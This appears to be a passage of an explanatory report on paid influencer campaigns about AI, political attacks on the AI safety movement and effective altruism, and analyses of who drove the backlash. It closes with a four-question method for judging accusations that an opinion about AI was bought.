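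In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced a larger set of paid posts. Many influencers' links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article they promoted, and the reporter connected that address to Urban Legend, which pays creators for clicks. More than 80 influencers on X appear to have taken part in at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Most of the campaigns supported the industry or the administration, and only three promoted articles that were cautious about AI. Most posts did not mention a sponsor.

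A shared tracking link is much better evidence of coordination than similar opinions, because people who independently agree do not send their readers through the same paid redirect. The link does not identify the client, however. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor, but the client behind most of the others is unknown.

### The case against the safety movement

The critics mainly target effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters have funded much of the research and campaigning on AI risk. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, calls this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relies on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a small circle of donors has spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

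Sacks argues that this "propaganda money" explains why only 39% of Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 83% of people in China. But Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for research as well as persuasion, and the two countries differ in many other ways. If the donors had created the distrust, Americans should mostly fear what the donors fear, but surveys have repeatedly found that Americans care more about jobs. This point is weaker for 2026, because safety groups now pay for messages about nearer-term harms too.

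The government joined the attack in the week after Coxon's warning. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, quotes Trump calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and listing them as hoaxes alongside the Russia investigation and climate change. Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and one possible answer is that they believe what they say.

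*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. These statements identify the movement's supporters and describe what they believe, but give no reason to think that the danger from AI is unreal.

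A more developed version of the argument appears in Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a system that reinforces itself:

1. AI companies commission safety tests.
2. Safety organisations carry them out and publicise alarming results.
3. Philanthropists subsidise journalists who report on the danger.
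4. Public fear leads to demands for more power for evaluators and regulators.

People who invest in AI companies also fund some of the organisations that assess them. The foundation writes that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees."

The worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable. An evaluator who gains work and influence from alarming results has a motive to find them, just as one who depends on a company's fees has a motive to find no problems. Publishing the tests so that others can repeat them would help in both cases.

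The foundation's examples are weaker. It devotes much of its attention to Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to an OpenAI programme on public participation, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to limit Trump's posts without banning him. It also mentions that the chief executive of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has supported open borders. Readers who dislike these positions may trust the two people less, but neither position affects whether a model can escape from a test.

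Some people who worry about AI fear that money softens advocates' warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would badly hurt them. If he is right, donors who hold shares in Anthropic may be making the movement's public message milder.

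### Who spread the backlash

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, turned the accusation of a coordinated campaign back on the critics. Using AI tools and keyword searches, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, all of which surged after Coxon's resignation. They include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

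Johnston concludes that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much to produce and amplify the attacks. These accounts included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that funds some of this advocacy. Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

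The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest were prominent in the backlash, but weaker evidence that anybody coordinated it. Opponents who had never spoken to each other would also have posted more after a thread with 173 million views, especially if AI rose more in public importance that week than in the whole previous year, as polling cited by Johnston suggests. Searching for known lines of attack finds the people who use them, but does not show what share of all critics have ties to the industry. Johnston did not report the same analysis for accounts that spread Coxon's warning, many of which might have ties to safety organisations.

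Johnston also has an interest. The analysis was published by Model Republic, which is linked to Johnston's employer, the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. That is a reason to check the method carefully. Johnston concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

### Checking an accusation

A reader who hears that somebody has bought an opinion about AI can ask four questions:

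1. Who paid whom, and what is the evidence?
2. What could the audience tell at the time, without looking anything up?
3. What evidence for the claim remains if one ignores the speaker?
4. What interest does the accuser have?

Suppose an industry lobbyist says that ControlAI bought SciShow to frighten people. ControlAI openly discusses the payment. Whether viewers understood it depends on how clearly the episode named ControlAI and whether they knew that the group campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. It would also have helped them to hear that Green leans the other way. The episode's claims about AI depend on the research behind them, which scientists who were not paid can confirm or dispute. The lobbyist has an obvious interest in discrediting ControlAI, so a viewer should watch the episode before accepting the accusation. The lobbyist would still have to show that ControlAI hid the payment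 or that the episode was wrong.

The Tech Oversight Project accuses Build American AI of deceiving people through Instagram and TikTok. The evidence of payment is strong, since the agency invited Lorenz to take part and several creators confirmed similar offers. The concealment was partial, because viewers of Madson's post could see that it was an advertisement but not that a group tied to the AI industry had paid for it. Madson told them that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and job creation. That may be true, but viewers would need evidence about jobs to judge it.

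Another problem is that one of the group's sample scripts has the creator begin by saying that she "just learned" how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI. A creator who already knew this would be lying about herself if she read the line, even if what it says about China were true. WIRED printed the script, so readers don't have to take the word of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the companies involved.
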